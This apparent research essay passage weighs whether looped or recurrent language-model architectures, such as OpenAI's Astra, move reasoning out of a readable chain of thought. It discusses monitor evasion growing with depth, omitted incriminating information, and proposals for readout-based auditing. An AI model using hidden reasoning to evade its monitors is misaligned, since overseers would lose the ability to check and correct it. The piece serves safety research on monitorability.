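Kahn found that several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent it might set. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, warned that OpenAI could greatly increase recurrence and eliminate the ability to monitor a model's chain of thought, according to Mynet's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zekâ tekniği endişe yarattı* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report. Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood's chief scientist, feared that developers would eventually move all or nearly all of a model's reasoning out of sight.

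In a reply quoted in *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, Greenblatt welcomed Pachocki's openness about depth but said Astra might have a "dial" that is set low for now. He asked whether OpenAI could improve Astra's performance by running it at a much greater depth after a little fine-tuning, whether its hidden reasoning was an unusually large advance, and whether its design made it natural to add far more depth in future models. Knowing Astra's current depth is not enough to answer these questions. Redwood's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks companies to share evidence on how monitorability varies with architecture and training.

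Users of a looped model like Huginn can make it deeper by choosing more iterations, whereas making an untied model deeper means training more layers. According to *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, a looped model is no more worrying than an untied one of equal depth, but developers are much more likely to build a very deep model by looping.

Adding more loops does not always help, however, as the results from Huginn and Ouro-1.4B showed. Raschka reports that Nanbeige's developers stopped at two passes because more brought small gains, slowed training and made it less stable. According to an AI-written literature summary in the blog post, the number of loops has fallen as looped models have grown, from an average of 32 in Huginn to two in the 20-billion-parameter Loopie. These results make a rapid move to hundreds of loops less likely, but they come from models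 much smaller than Astra.

There is also no agreed limit on how much hidden depth is safe. The researcher Fabien Roger has proposed that a model still reasons primarily in text if it never runs more than 100,000 operations in a row without passing through something like words. But a threshold like this means little unless it specifies how to count operations. Roger counts about 400 in one pass of GPT-3, which would allow 250 passes. Sheffield and colleagues' formula gives roughly 8,000 per pass, which would allow only about 12.

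Geoffrey Irving objects to any generous limit on depth. The circuit-complexity experts he consulted told him that a bound on depth has to be very low before it rules out much. In his view, a model that writes a token only after hundreds of layers would be working under a "fake bound".

The blog post cites a rough estimate by Joey Yudelson that six to eight times as many layers would double a model's ability to evade monitors on one test. Doubling the depth would therefore have a smaller effect. The estimate is for separate layers, and loops may add less ability.

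### The argument that loops are just more layers

Raschka thinks the concern about looping is exaggerated. He wrote in his first note on the subject that reusing layers does not in itself suppress a visible chain of thought. The reuse adds computation before the next token, as ordinary layers do. If Astra writes less because it computes more per token, a larger model without loops could also write less. He compares GPT-5.6 Luna with the larger GPT-5.6 Sol. Luna uses about 80 percent more tokens at similar performance, but he doubts that anyone considers Sol much less interpretable because it uses fewer.

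The comparison with added layers is sound at a fixed depth and agrees with how both research groups measure depth. It is less informative about a design whose depth can change after training. Raschka also argues that the only valid worry would be that looped models present fake reasoning more often than other models, and he sees no strong evidence that they do. That standard is too narrow, because an auditor also loses information when a chain of thought is accurate but leaves out steps. OpenAI's finding that Astra includes less incriminating information concerns such omissions.

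### The argument that loops are readable

Other researchers expect looping to help auditors. If training allows a model to stop after any loop, its state has to be close to a usable prediction after each one. A developer could record the most probable token after every loop and give this record to a monitor along with the written chain of thought.

Such a record would be quick to review. Olszowiec and colleagues found that Ouro-2.6B reaches its final prediction for most tokens in the first loop, so a monitor could concentrate on the few tokens where later loops changed the prediction.

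But the record would contain successive predictions of the next token, which may not be intermediate results. If Ouro is about to write 7, each loop has to predict 7, and an intermediate result of 6 that helps produce it may never be the top prediction. The argument also depends on how the model was trained, since early readouts can be wrong with high confidence if training gave feedback only after the final loop. OpenAI has not published how it trained Astra, so outsiders cannot tell whether its intermediate states would be readable.

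Better interpretability tools might recover more than the next token. Redwood Research mentions work at Google DeepMind that often successfully interpreted the hidden states that DiffusionGemma, a text diffusion model, passes between steps. Redwood doubts that such methods can fully replace written reasoning and predicts that they will become less effective as models grow, but it cites no measurements to support these judgements.

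### Which of the five claims each position needs

People on different sides of this dispute can agree that loops perform reasoning and still mean different things by it.

| Position | Claims it depends on |
|---|---|
| Many more loops could move reasoning out of sight (Shlegeris, Greenblatt) | Same output, on tasks that now require written steps |
| Loops add hidden computation just as layers do (Raschka) | None |
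| A limit on depth helps keep reasoning in text (Pachocki) | None |
| Auditors can follow reasoning by reading the loops | Readable subresults, as in ordered subresults, and causal use |

The worry about adding more loops depends only on whether loops can replace written steps. Huginn's low scores without written steps are evidence against this in existing pretrained models, but LOTUS is evidence that training can change this. The answer-only version of LOTUS kept most of the accuracy with few readable steps, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would have little reason to keep the steps readable.

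Reading the loops requires more, and the evidence that the model causally uses its subresults is much weaker in Ouro and Huginn than in the small multi-hop models. An auditor does not need the subresults to appear in order or one per loop. That alignment would make the work easier, though, because a single decoder would serve every loop.

Checking whether a written chain accurately reflects a model's reasoning also requires comparing the hidden subresults with the written ones. The same-chain claim is about this comparison, and the experiments on looped models described here have not tested it. Ouro-Thinking would be a good model to start with, because it both loops and writes out its steps. An experimenter could change a subresult inside the loop and check whether the written steps change with the answer. If the answer changed but the written steps did not, the chain would be leaving out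 something the answer depends on.
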